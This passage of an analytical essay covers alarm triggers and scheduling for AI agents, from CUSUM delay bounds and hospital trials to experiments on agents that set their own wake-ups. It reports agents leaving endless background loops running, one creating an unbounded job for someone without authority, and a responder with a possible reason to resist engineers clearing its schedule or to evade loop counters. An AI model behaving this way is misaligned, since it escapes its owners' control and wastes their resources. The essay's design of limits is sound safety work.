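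Statisticians have worked out how much delay a designer must accept in return for fewer false alarms. The standard tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let $x_n$ be the $n$-th measurement, and let $f_0(x)$ and $f_1(x)$ be the probabilities of seeing the value $x$ when the system is healthy and when it is faulty. The trigger stores a single number, which it updates at each check:

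$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right).$$

It raises the alarm when $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. The logarithm is positive if the measurement looks more like a fault and negative if it looks more like normal operation. In a healthy system the sum therefore keeps falling back to zero, and after a fault it climbs by $D$ per check on average, where $D$ is the average of the logarithm when the fault is present. $D$ measures how far the fault shifts the data (its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Setting $h = \ln N$ keeps false alarms down to about one in $N$ checks or fewer, and the sum needs roughly $h/D$ checks to get that high. Hence

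$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln N}{D}.$$

Suppose the payment service measures its response time once a minute. Healthy readings follow a bell curve, and a fault raises the average by one standard deviation. If $x_n$ is the number of standard deviations above the healthy average, the logarithm is $x_n - \tfrac12$ and $D = 0.5$. For one false alarm in 10,000 checks, or about one a week, the delay is $9.2/0.5$, or about 18 minutes.

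A rule that stores nothing between checks does far worse on the same data than one that stores a single number. To keep false alarms to one in 10,000 checks, it would have to raise an alarm only for readings at least 3.7 standard deviations above the average. After the fault, a reading that high turns up about once in 300 checks, so the rule would take around five hours to detect it.

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, cutting false alarms by a factor of 100, from one a week to one every two years, raises the delay only from 18 minutes to 28. The size of the fault matters much more. If the fault shifts the average by half a standard deviation instead of a whole one, $D$ falls to 0.125 and, at one false alarm a week, the delay rises from 18 minutes to 74.

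Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become rarer, no other rule using the same measurements can do appreciably better than $\ln N/D$ in the worst case. An AI model that watches the same response times is subject to the same bound. It can beat the running sum only by using other information, such as customers' complaints, which would raise $D$. So it may be worth improving the sensor even when a more sophisticated trigger would not help. The result assumes that successive measurements are independent and that the designer knows what a fault looks like. In practice, errors come in bursts and traffic at noon differs from traffic at night, so a CUSUM will give more false alarms than the formula predicts unless someone adjusts it for these patterns.

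### What happened when hospitals tried it

Hospitals have tested simple triggers with people as the responders. When a patient on an ordinary ward deteriorates, a medical emergency team comes, treats the patient or arranges a move to intensive care, and then leaves. In the largest early trial, ward staff were supposed to call the team if a patient's breathing rate was below 5 or above 36 a minute, pulse was below 40 or above 140, or systolic blood pressure was below 90. A few other criteria were similar, and staff could also call if they were seriously worried.

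*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. Over six months, staff called an emergency team 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new teams and 3.1 times in the others. Yet the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the new teams and 5.86 without them, a difference that chance could easily produce ($p = 0.640$).

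The trouble may have come before the team got involved. Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, reports that fewer than half of the patients urgently admitted to intensive care in MERIT had met the criteria. If the two figures describe the same patients, fewer than one in six of those admitted had both met the criteria and had the team called for them. Better criteria would help with the patients the rule missed, but not with those who met the existing criteria and for whom nobody called.

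Doctors call this second problem afferent limb failure, after the nerves that carry signals towards the brain. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* defines it as failing to activate the team, or activating it late, when a patient meets the criteria. It can happen because staff miss the abnormal sign, fail to record it, or fail to act on the record. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, found it in 22.1% of 285 activations at a Portuguese hospital. This sample left out patients for whom nobody ever called the team, so the true rate was presumably higher.

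Software can alert the response team automatically while the rule that triggers the alert stays simple. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital before and after it installed a system that sent abnormal vital signs straight to the response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The lack of a comparison group is a real weakness, because in MERIT cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell over time across the two groups of hospitals combined. The result is consistent with the idea that alerting the team reliably matters as much as having a sophisticated rule.

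Others concluded that the trigger should be more sophisticated. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, a commentary on MERIT, suggested that more sensitive criteria, more frequent assessments or more advanced monitoring might find more of the patients at risk. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. Every hour, a statistical model combined each patient's laboratory results, vital signs, other illnesses and length of stay into a risk score. The system raised an alert when the estimated risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours reached 8%. This produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients and caught 49% of deteriorations.

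The alert went first to a specially trained nurse at another site, who reviewed the patient's records and, if necessary, contacted a rapid-response nurse. The rapid-response nurse then assessed the patient and called the doctor. Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which the system sent an alert with 28,462 in which the patient reached the same score before the system was running. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

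That is a large effect, but it's hard to say how much of it came from the model. Kaiser introduced the system hospital by hospital, mostly in an order that suited its implementation teams, so this was not a randomised trial. The hospitals also gained remote nurses who checked that staff followed up each alert, and rapid-response nurses who were on duty around the clock with no other patients. Even this model missed half the deteriorations. The hospital evidence doesn't rule out a benefit from better prediction, but the clearest failure in MERIT was that staff often didn't act on a simple rule, and Kaiser fixed that as well as improving the rule.

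### Experiments with AI triggers

In 2026 several groups compared plain rules with learned triggers for AI agents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, tested nine triggers for an assistant that monitors someone's work at a computer and sometimes offers help. After each event, such as the user opening a file or searching the web, the trigger determines whether to start a language model that writes a suggestion.

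The triggers are scored by AUC, the probability that a trigger ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect trigger scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives one AUC for identifying moments when the user needed help and another for identifying moments when any suggestion would have been wrong. The plain rule looks up the verb in the event ("opened", "searched") and returns the share of training events with that verb in which the user needed help.

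| Trigger | AUC, help needed | AUC, help unwelcome | Time per event on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb lookup | 0.585 | 0.496 | 0.0003 ms |
| Language model, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.668 | 0.504 | 40.4 ms |
| Language model, 8 billion parameters | 0.644 | 0.597 | 78.6 ms |
| Language model that writes a suggestion first | 0.505 | 0.485 | 3,927 ms |
| Graph model | 0.738 | 0.639 | 11.13 ms |

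The best-performing trigger is a neural network that represents events, files and applications as a graph, so that repeated edits to one file are connected. It has 1.16 million trainable parameters and relies on a fixed text encoder with another 109 million. It beat language models many times its size, but these were small by current standards, so the comparison doesn't show how well a leading model would do as the trigger.

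The plain rule did badly, and on unwelcome help it was no better than chance. Two conventional statistical models that used 65 features of each event were no better, with scores of 0.499 and 0.500. This is the opposite of the payment example, probably because no simple measurement shows whether a person would welcome help. The graph model wasn't very good either. Its AUC of 0.738 means it puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. When it controlled the trigger, the benchmark's automated judge still rejected between 32% and 49% of the suggestions, depending on the language model that wrote them. Needlessly restarting a payment service would do more harm than making a bad suggestion, which a user can ignore.

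*HiMe* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a health assistant for smartwatch data in which a language model writes the triggers. The user describes in ordinary language what to look out for, and the model turns this into rules, each with a signal, a threshold, a time window and a minimum gap between alarms. The rules run continuously, using almost no computation, and start the model only when one of them fires. The experiment compared this with polling, in which the same model analysed the data every five minutes. The experimenters inserted 47 artificial anomalies per model into real recordings, such as sudden jumps in heart rate and a fall in blood oxygen to 86%.

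With one model of 8 billion parameters, the triggered version identified 89% of anomalies and polling identified 69%, while the triggered version used 76 times fewer tokens, the units of text that language models process. Two larger models did somewhat worse with triggers than with polling (43% against 57%, and 52% against 58%). But the percentages for triggers count only the anomalies on which a trigger fired, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. If the 8-billion-parameter model's rules fired on half the anomalies, it would have identified about 45% of the total. To match polling, its rules had to fire on at least 78%, assuming that polling did equally well on the rest. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for the saving in tokens than for the claim about detection. The Portuguese hospital's figures have the same gap, because they also leave out the cases in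 which an alarm should have gone off but didn't.

The test also favored the rules because the inserted anomalies were of the same kinds as those listed in the request that the model turned into rules, such as spikes, slow heart rate and low blood oxygen. It didn't measure whether the rules would catch a problem that the request hadn't mentioned.

A third experiment concerns agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent usually acts, waits for a fixed time and takes another screenshot, so it may look before a page has loaded or click on something that has moved. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adds a watcher, a model with 0.8 billion parameters that answers up to 16 fixed questions about the screen, such as whether a dialog box has appeared. Ordinary code compares the answers with fixed thresholds, then interrupts the agent's reasoning, discards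 an outdated click, or wakes the agent because the screen is ready.

On 49 web tasks with changing screens, the agent succeeded 44.2% of the time with the watcher, 33.3% with a fixed two-second wait, and 30.6% with rules that only measured how many pixels had changed. With a watcher more than 30 times larger, it succeeded 32.7% of the time, no better than with the fixed wait, partly because each call took 7.6 seconds. However, a separate implementation of the same two-second wait reached 39.5% in the main experiment, so differences of a few points here may be noise. The time savings are clearer, since on 100 desktop tasks the watcher cut the time spent outside the agent's reasoning from 197 to 133 seconds per task, with about the same success rate.

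Su and colleagues explain that the pixel rules failed because a page can stop moving while it is still loading, and a clock can keep moving on a page that is ready. Stillness is easy to measure, but the agent needs to know whether the page is ready. Their design therefore uses a learned sensor and leaves the decision to a few thresholds. This fits Lorden's result that the gains come from better information.

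### Small and checkable are different things

Real failures create steady pressure to make triggers cleverer. In Google's chapter, the rules grow from one comparison to eight to handle slow leaks, finished incidents and tickets, and Google concedes that so many parameters can be hard to manage. In a Google team of 10 to 12 engineers, one or two typically have monitoring as their main job. Even so, Google avoids "magic" systems that learn their own thresholds, and wants everyone on the team to be able to understand how a fault leads to an alert.

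Computing requirements are no longer much of an argument against learned triggers. The graph model takes up about 220 megabytes and runs on a laptop. But learned triggers are still hard to check, because nobody can find their blind spots by reading a million parameters. With the one-hour burn-rate rule, anyone who reads it can work out that it will never fire at a steady 1% error rate, and can add the six-hour rule before such a fault occurs.

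Reading the rule and doing one multiplication can also expose a setting that makes an alarm useless. Suppose a company copies the one-hour rule to a less important service with a target of 90%. The permitted error rate is now 10%, so the rule fires only if errors exceed $14.4 \times 10\% = 144\%$ of requests, which is impossible.

The designer has to test a learned trigger instead. If it catches all of 3,000 randomly chosen faults, the designer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 faults of that kind. But a payment service may have only a few serious breakdowns a year, so nearly all of the 3,000 would have to be artificial and would represent only faults that somebody had thought of. Software can prove some facts about small neural networks, but someone first has to state precisely what the network should do. That is difficult for conditions like "the user needs help"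 and unnecessary for conditions that a plain rule could already test.

Several of these designs lie in between. Kaiser's model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. A doctor can inspect the weight on each input, even if the combined effect is hard to foresee. In Su and colleagues' system, the thresholds are readable, but a neural network produces the numbers they are applied to. HiMe goes furthest towards combining intelligence with a checkable trigger. A language model does the difficult work of writing the rule once, and the system then runs on a threshold and a time window that a person can read and approve.

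When a plain rule catches the worst faults and a learned model might catch more, the designer can let either one start the responder. The model can then cause unnecessary runs, but it can't prevent a run that the rule triggers. If the designer instead uses the model to filter the rule's alarms, it can prevent such a run. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried their graph model as a filter on two existing assistants, and it removed 21% and 25% of the calls to the language model while slightly improving the overall score. That is worthwhile when the worst outcome is a missed suggestion. In the payment service, the same filter could suppress the alarm for a total outage, and no one could have discovered this by reading the model.

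## What happens when AI agents set their own wake-up times?

Suppose the payment service's responder restarts a server in minute 28 of its 30-minute run, leaving too little time to see whether the errors return. It would make sense for the responder to schedule another run for ten minutes later, and many agent systems allow that. But the second run can schedule a third, and so on, because the 30-minute limit applies to each run and not to the whole series.

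### How bounded runs become an endless job

If every run schedules another to start as soon as it finishes, the payment service gets 48 runs a day, or 17,520 a year. Each run stays within its time limit, but an AI system is working on the service all year. The designer assigned continuous monitoring to an alert rule that checks one number, but with chained runs, the job returns to the AI responders, which can reason and choose among repairs.

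Letting the responder book a successor also weakens the safety argument for a cut-off, which assumes that nothing after minute 30 counts towards the responder's task. If a successor can finish the job, later minutes do count, and the responder has a reason to avoid anything that might stop the successor, such as an engineer clearing the schedule. As in the general argument about self-preservation, it is uncertain whether the responder would act on that reason.

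Many chains will end because some run finds nothing left to do. If a run books $m$ successors on average, the expected number of runs in the whole chain, including the first, is

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m} \quad \text{if } m < 1.$$

If 95% of runs book one successor and the rest book none, the average chain has 20 runs and uses ten hours of responder time. At 99%, it has 100 runs and uses 50 hours. If every run books one, the chain never ends. $m$ depends on whether the responder judges the job finished, so the designer doesn't set it directly. A responder looking after a payment service can always argue that the service might fail again.

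Chains grow much faster if a run may book more than one successor. Suppose each run books two, one to watch the servers and one to watch the database, and both start as soon as it finishes. The number of responders then doubles every half hour, so 1,024 are running five hours after the first one started.

The designer could tell the responder to number each run in its notes, such as "run 7 of 10", and stop at ten. That will often work, but the tenth run may start a new count because it found a new fault, or an earlier run may lose the note. To guarantee a limit, the dispatcher has to keep the count where no run can change it. It gives each booking a number one higher than that of the run that made it, and rejects any booking above a limit $N$. A chain in which each run books one successor then uses at most $30N$ minutes of responder time, whatever reason run $N$ gives for continuing. Similarly,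 if the dispatcher starts no runs after an expiry date, the last run ends within 30 minutes of that date.

Successors have to inherit the count or the date. If each booking is a new job with a new count, the chain never reaches the limit. A limit on chain length also doesn't limit branching. With $N = 16$ and two successors per run, the dispatcher would permit 65,535 runs, so it also needs a limit on total runs across the whole family.

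Amazon Web Services (AWS) already uses a counter like this for ordinary programs in Lambda, a service that runs a customer's program whenever a certain event occurs. A program that reads a message from a queue and writes its result to the same queue will start itself again. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, AWS therefore attaches a count to each event, and after about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next and notifies the customer. With 30-minute runs, the same limit would allow about eight hours of work.

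But the count travels through a software library inside the customer's program, which is only partly outside the run. AWS doesn't detect loops in programs that use an old version of the library, or loops that pass through a service it doesn't track, such as its DynamoDB database. Customers can also switch the protection off if they want a loop. AWS designed the protection for accidents, and it is good at stopping them, but an AI responder looking for a way to continue could find a route that resets the count.

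Some agent systems limit the rate instead. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a program for running a long-lived agent that can create and change its own scheduled jobs. By default, the program allows 20 self-started cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour, and skips further jobs until the hourly allowance renews. This limit keeps the doubling from getting far, but a chain can still continue indefinitely, at up to 175,200 cycles a year.

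### Agents that give up or keep checking

A chain can also end while someone still needs it. If an hourly run has a 1% chance of failing to book the next, the chain has an 18% chance of lasting a week. A 99% chance of lasting a year would require a failure rate of about one in 870,000 runs. A fixed timer doesn't depend on the last run, and Claude Code's fallback wake-up gives a run that failed to book the next one another chance to do so.

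*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes Hive, a system for running coding agents. An agent in Hive can register its own recurring job, or it can wait for work from a supervisor program that an operating system timer wakes. Hive's production version uses the supervisor for every agent, because agents that maintained their own loops would silently stop, wait for input or lose track of what they were doing. According to the paper, switching to the supervisor eliminated those failures.

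*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents wait. It sets 100 tasks on imitations of ten popular kinds of website, such as email, calendars and share trading. Each site plays back a script of events while the agent watches for a particular one, such as a share price reaching $520. In 38 tasks the agent only has to report the event. In another 42 it also has to act, for example by opening messages to look for an attachment or applying for a job. In the remaining 20 the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end.

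The experiment compared two tools for waiting. With `sleep`, which is self-triggering, the agent chooses a number of seconds and wakes when they have passed, regardless of what has happened in the meantime. With `wait_for`, the agent writes a condition in ordinary language and sets a maximum wait. About once a second, a small program compares the text of the web page with an earlier copy and, if it finds a new change, asks the language model whether the change meets the condition. The agent resumes when the answer is yes or the time runs out.

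The tasks normally last up to ten minutes, but the experimenters also extended them to 40 minutes. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested.

| | `wait_for`, 10 minutes | `sleep`, 10 minutes | `wait_for`, 40 minutes | `sleep`, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved out of 100 | 75 | 68 | 69 | 56 |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
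| Median reaction time | 52 seconds | 42 seconds | 55 seconds | 39 seconds |

Agents with `sleep` cost so much because they often slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, or didn't use the tool at all. Making the tasks four times as long therefore made them about four times as expensive, while the cost with `wait_for` only doubled. Because they checked so often, agents with `sleep` did react slightly faster when they succeeded.

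In the long test, most failures with `sleep` came from agents that gave up before the event happened. In the short test, GPT-5.4 sometimes ended a task by reporting that it had checked and found nothing, as though the user had asked for a single check. For upkeep, stopping early is worse than making an unnecessary check, because no agent keeps watching once a responder stops scheduling its own wake-ups.

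The cost difference is far too large to be chance, but the gap in tasks solved is less certain. Treating the two sets of 100 results as independent samples gives the 13-task gap a $p$-value of about 0.06. In the ten-minute test, agents using `wait_for` solved 11 more tasks than those using `sleep` when they only had to watch, but four fewer when they had to act. They probably did worse on the second group because `wait_for` watches only the open page, and what the agent needs may be inside a conversation it hasn't opened. With two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5 9B, the choice of tool made almost no difference to the number of tasks solved, though `sleep` still cost about twice as much.

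### Fixed schedules over weeks of replayed events

Forty minutes is a short time for upkeep. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over periods of two weeks to two months by replaying real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts. The agent sees only what was public at the simulated time, and the clock jumps forward whenever the agent waits. The experiment used eight models cheap enough to run for simulated weeks, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, luna and terra.

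Each model tried three ways of deciding when to act. In the first, it had a `sleep` tool. In the second, it wrote a watcher, a small program that waits or checks for something and then returns control to the model. In the third, a fixed schedule started a bounded run, for example every six hours, and the agent could add wake-ups but couldn't change the schedule itself. The table shows the average score across the eight models, where 100 is perfect.

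| Task | Sleep | Watcher | Scheduled jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a digest of popular posts every day | 92 | 92 | 99 |
| Report three market prices every hour | 68 | 88 | 85 |
| Enter companies' financial filings in a web form | 28 | 50 | 55 |
| Keep a trading account in order on a broker's website | 54 | 47 | 63 |
| Warn of a jump in a betting market before it happens | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Judge from the news when a question has been settled | 9 | 10 | 10 |
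| Recommend new posts that will become popular | 33 | 34 | 27 |
| Keep forecasts on 60 questions up to date | −7 | −3 | −20 |

Scheduled jobs did best on most of the routine work. Their advantage was clearest on the filings task, where six of the eight models scored higher with scheduled jobs than with sleep, one scored lower, and one scored zero with both. Agents that controlled their own sleep sometimes skipped whole days. Jin and colleagues report a reliable advantage on the broker task too, but in their full results four models did better with scheduled jobs and four with sleep. The average was higher with scheduled jobs because of a few large gains, such as Claude Haiku's rise from 29 to 74.

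On the forecasting task, always giving the overall frequency of "yes" answers would score zero, and worse forecasts score below zero. Seven of the eight models did worse with scheduled jobs than with sleep. The scheduled agents woke most often and pushed their forecasts towards certainty over successive wake-ups, so they made many confident mistakes. Needless runs carry a similar risk for the payment service.

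A schedule also doesn't guarantee that an agent will do its work. In one run with scheduled jobs, an agent based on Qwen 3.7 Plus woke every time but did nothing. In the most striking failure with sleep, a Claude Haiku agent delivered its daily digest for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. Haiku averaged 96 on the digest with a fixed daily schedule and 42 with sleep.

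Few agents that set their own wake-up times adapted them to circumstances. On the popular-posts task, agents with the sleep tool usually chose an interval at the start and kept it, and their typical interval changed by less than an hour from one week to the next. A Qwen agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38. A recommendation earned nothing once a post was six hours old, so the 12-hour agent was bound to miss many posts, but it never shortened its interval.

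One exception was GPT-5.6 terra, which predicted at midnight on 6 March that the coming US jobs report would move a betting market on interest rates. It slept until 13:40 and issued a correct alert one minute before the price fell. Agents planned ahead like this in three runs with watchers but in none with scheduled jobs, although agents with scheduled jobs could also have booked an extra wake-up.

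Agents that write watchers can sometimes avoid waking at all. For the hourly prices, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weakest models, wrote programs that checked the prices and sent the reports themselves. It got 99.8% of reports right, compared with 57% using sleep and 37% using scheduled jobs. GPT-5.6 terra got every report right for two weeks at an average total cost of $0.23. Watchers can also get stuck in endless loops, so the test environment stops any program that executes 200,000 lines without waiting.

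These comparisons rest on only three to six runs per combination of model and method, and differences between repeated runs of the same setup were the largest source of variation on every task. With the sleep tool, GPT-5.6 luna averaged 68 on the hourly prices with a standard deviation of 43, because some runs were nearly perfect and others failed badly. With scheduled jobs, it averaged 99.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. That consistency may matter more for upkeep than the average score does. But on the tasks of warning about price jumps and spotting settled questions, runs varied about equally under all three methods.

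### Short requests that leave something running

The agents in these experiments had an end date and a budget. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents without such limits. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts, a shared chat server, and computers on which they could run any command. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that by default wakes an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, and can also start jobs at set times. The agent can edit the checklist, so it can give its future runs new work even if its wake-up times are fixed.

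The scheduled tasks often failed to fire, and people had to notice and restart them. An upgrade during the study fixed some faults. Even after that, the agents rarely used the scheduler to pursue a goal of their own without explicit instructions, and they usually asked people what to do next. This is some evidence against the idea that any agent with a scheduler will start building chains.

The endless processes came from ordinary requests. One researcher, who didn't own the agents, asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then asked Ash to record the time of each check in one file and watch for the record going out of date. Ash started two background programs in endless loops, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what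 would happen with ten files, Ash listed the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. It left the two existing loops running and offered to build a larger version.

Next, the researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages with a thought and a further question. The two agents continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and designed a protocol for coordinating agents. Flux also created a scheduled job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

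A rate limit wouldn't have stopped this loop, which used about 280 tokens an hour, less than a thousandth of the allowance in *Springdrift*. A counter like Lambda's could have stopped it after about 16 replies if the chat messages had carried the count. An expiry rule in the scheduler would eventually have ended Flux's job, but not Ash's two programs, which Ash started without the scheduler. Limits on scheduling therefore work only if a run can't leave other programs running when it ends. Shapira and colleagues didn't measure how often any of this happens, since a few cases were enough to show that it can.

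### When permission ends before the trigger does

Flux's job also raises the question of who authorised it, because the person who requested it had no authority over the agents. The job would have kept using the owner's server after that person had lost interest.

Even a properly authorised trigger can keep firing after its permission has ended. Suppose an engineer tells the responder in March to restart the payment servers every night until a supplier fixes a fault in its software. The supplier fixes the fault in April and the engineer leaves in May, but the restarts continue because the trigger only checks whether it is 3 a.m.

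Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, class the conditions that start an agent as "trigger state" and treat a trigger as a commitment to act when a condition holds. The agent needs current authority each time it fires, since an action someone approved last week may no longer be allowed today. If $C(t)$ means that the condition holds at time $t$ and $A(t)$ means that the permission is still valid, the trigger should fire only when both are true:

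$$\text{fire at } t \iff C(t) \land A(t).$$

A scheduler that checks permission only when someone creates the trigger, at time $t_0$, uses $A(t_0)$ forever. Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of the works dealt with authority. The few tests of triggers measure whether an agent remembers to act on a stored condition, but not whether it notices that it is no longer allowed to.

A dispatcher can easily check whether the engineer's account is active and whether anyone has withdrawn the permission. It can detect that the reason for the restarts has gone only if someone recorded that reason in a form a program can test, such as the version number of the supplier's software. But if the engineer had also set up the nightly backups, a strict check at every firing would stop those too on the day the account closed. To avoid this, the company would have to keep a list of triggers and transfer a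 departing employee's triggers to someone else before the account closes.

### Who may create, change and renew a trigger

The most permissive rule gives all these rights to the agent. Nous Research's Hermes Agent, for example, can create, pause, edit and remove its own scheduled jobs. This is convenient because the user can ask for any change in plain language. But if the scheduling tool is available during every run, each run can schedule another.

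Under the strictest rule, only people can create triggers. This prevents chains that go through the scheduler, but it also prevents the ten-minute check on a restarted server and the well-timed alert about the jobs report. A compromise is to let a run book one-time wake-ups to follow up on its own work, with each wake-up inheriting the chain's count and expiry date, and to require a person's approval for anything that repeats. OpenClaw's scheduler already has an option to delete one-time jobs after they run, so that finished jobs don't pile up.

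Letting an agent edit or delete a trigger is more dangerous when the trigger belongs to the owner. An agent that could postpone the payment service's alarm by three weeks could cause the same gap as the Haiku agent that woke up too late. In the scheduled version of ReLiveGym, the agent can add wake-ups and change the ones it added, but it can't change the basic schedule, so it can't reduce checking below that minimum.

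That rule means paying for runs that have nothing to do. On the popular-posts task, Claude Haiku with scheduled jobs used up its budget after an average of 23% of the month. The budget was a hard limit set from outside, so nobody did the work for the other 77%. Letting the agent lengthen the interval up to a maximum, as Claude Code does, saves some of this money.

Limits on the number of active triggers are easier to enforce, but they don't limit how long a chain of tasks can continue. OpenAI allows between three and 15 active tasks in ChatGPT, depending on the user's plan, and Anthropic allows 50 per session in Claude Code. These caps restrict branching, but each finished task makes room for another, so a chain with only one active task at a time could continue forever, even under a cap of three. A cap of 15 would also prevent a user with 15 useful tasks from adding another.

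Expiry by default deals with forgotten chains, and its period determines how often people must renew triggers and how long useless ones keep running. A trigger that expires every $T$ days needs $365/T$ renewals a year for as long as someone needs it. If it stops being useful at a random moment, it runs for another $T/2$ days on average. Claude Code's seven-day expiry therefore requires 52 renewals a year and allows three and a half days of pointless runs, while a 90-day expiry requires four renewals and allows 45 days. With seven-day expiry, a company with 15 weekly triggers would have to approve 780 renewals a year, and whoever does that is unlikely to think about each one.

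Whether a task expires also depends on who can renew it. In Claude Code, renewing a recurring task means creating it again, and Claude can do that itself. If a run made a copy on the sixth day, the copy would get a new seven-day limit. To enforce the original limit, the designer has to withhold the creation tool from scheduled runs or make copies inherit the original expiry date.

According to CMOtech, a technology news site, ChatGPT may automatically pause tasks that nobody attends to, instead of using a set date. That works for a daily news summary that the user has stopped reading. It would work badly for the payment service, because a good alarm may have nothing to report for months, and nobody looks at it until it does.

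The owner's alarm and the agent's follow-ups therefore need different defaults. A follow-up should expire unless a person renews it, since forgetting to renew it usually means, at worst, a missed check while the owner's alarm still works. The owner's alarm should stay on until a named person removes it, because if it expired unnoticed, the next breakdown wouldn't start a responder.

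## Why would a simpler standing component be safer?

An alarm that stays on for years should need as little supervision as possible, and the usual advice is to keep it simple, for three reasons. Designers can check a simple component completely. A component that can't plan has no use for spare servers or its own survival. A component with few permissions can't do much damage. As the table shows, a component may have some of these advantages without the others.

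| Standing component | Can a designer check every case? | Does it plan? | What can it do directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert rule in the payment service | Yes | No | Start the responder |
| Nightly timer that holds an administrator password | Yes | No | Anything on the server |
| Neural network that picks the moment to start an assistant | No | No | Start the assistant |
| Language model told to watch for anything unusual | No | Possibly | Read files and raise an alarm |

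### What the arguments need

The worry about endless goals was that an agent could work out that staying switched on would help. The alert rule only compares two numbers, and the comparison doesn't involve the future, so its output today is the same whether or not an engineer plans to delete it tomorrow. This argument applies regardless of size. The neural network in the table could have a million parameters, too many for anyone to check every case, and still only score the present moment.

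But the planning argument also has to cover whatever sets the rule. Suppose the company has an AI system adjust the alert threshold every week to minimise downtime over the year. The rule that compares readings with the threshold still doesn't plan, but the system that adjusts the threshold has a long-range goal and a lasting influence on the payment service. Training a trigger can cause a similar problem if developers reward it for low downtime over several months, because that favours anything that lowers downtime, including behaviour they didn't foresee. Scoring it on whether each alarm was right favours accurate alarms instead.

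Having no plans also doesn't prevent a component from causing accidents. A mistyped command in the nightly timer could erase the server's disk.

Limited permissions still help after a component has gone wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended listing what a program may do instead of what it may not, so that a forgotten item leads to a refusal. Their principle of least privilege limits the list to what the program needs for its job, which for the alert rule is one item.

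A designer who counts only an alert rule's direct effects will overestimate this protection. A rule that is only permitted to start the responder can indirectly cause anything the responder is permitted to do, including any number of server restarts. If the responder held an administrator password, a faulty alert rule could lead to almost anything. Permissions also limit only what a component does, so restricting them can't prevent an alarm from failing to ring.

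### Thirty-two cases

A simpler component is easier to check, and this advantage is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the payment service's dispatcher has three yes/no inputs: whether the alarm is on, whether a timer has run out, and whether an engineer has pressed the stop button. It can be in one of four states: idle, running a responder, cooling down for ten minutes after a run, or stopped. That makes $2^3 \times 4 = 32$ cases. The designer can list the right response to each on a single page and test them all in less than a second.

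A language model in the same place, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, could receive $100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$ different 1,000-token prompts. The observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms, so no amount of testing could cover a noticeable share of those prompts.

The dispatcher's 32 tests also cover every sequence of events, however long, provided that its next step depends only on its inputs and which of the four states it is in. If a programmer had added a run counter that overflows after 65,535, the dispatcher could pass all 32 tests and still break after five years of starting a run every 40 minutes. So the tester also has to read the program to make sure it stores nothing besides its current state.

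A rule can have too many possible inputs to test and still be easy to verify. The one-hour burn-rate rule averages the error rate over the last hour. If it stores 60 one-minute readings, each between 0 and 1,000 failed requests, there are about $10^{180}$ possible hours. But the rule depends only on the average, and an extra failed request can only raise the average, so a few lines of algebra cover every case. No comparably short proof shows that a language model will raise the alarm when it should.

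More awkwardly, the 32 cases describe the dispatcher's program but not the computer it runs on. That ten-line program relies on an operating system, a network and a clock, and a failure in any of them can stop it from working. Whether anyone can check the standing component depends heavily on how many of these supporting parts count as part of it.

### The reference monitor

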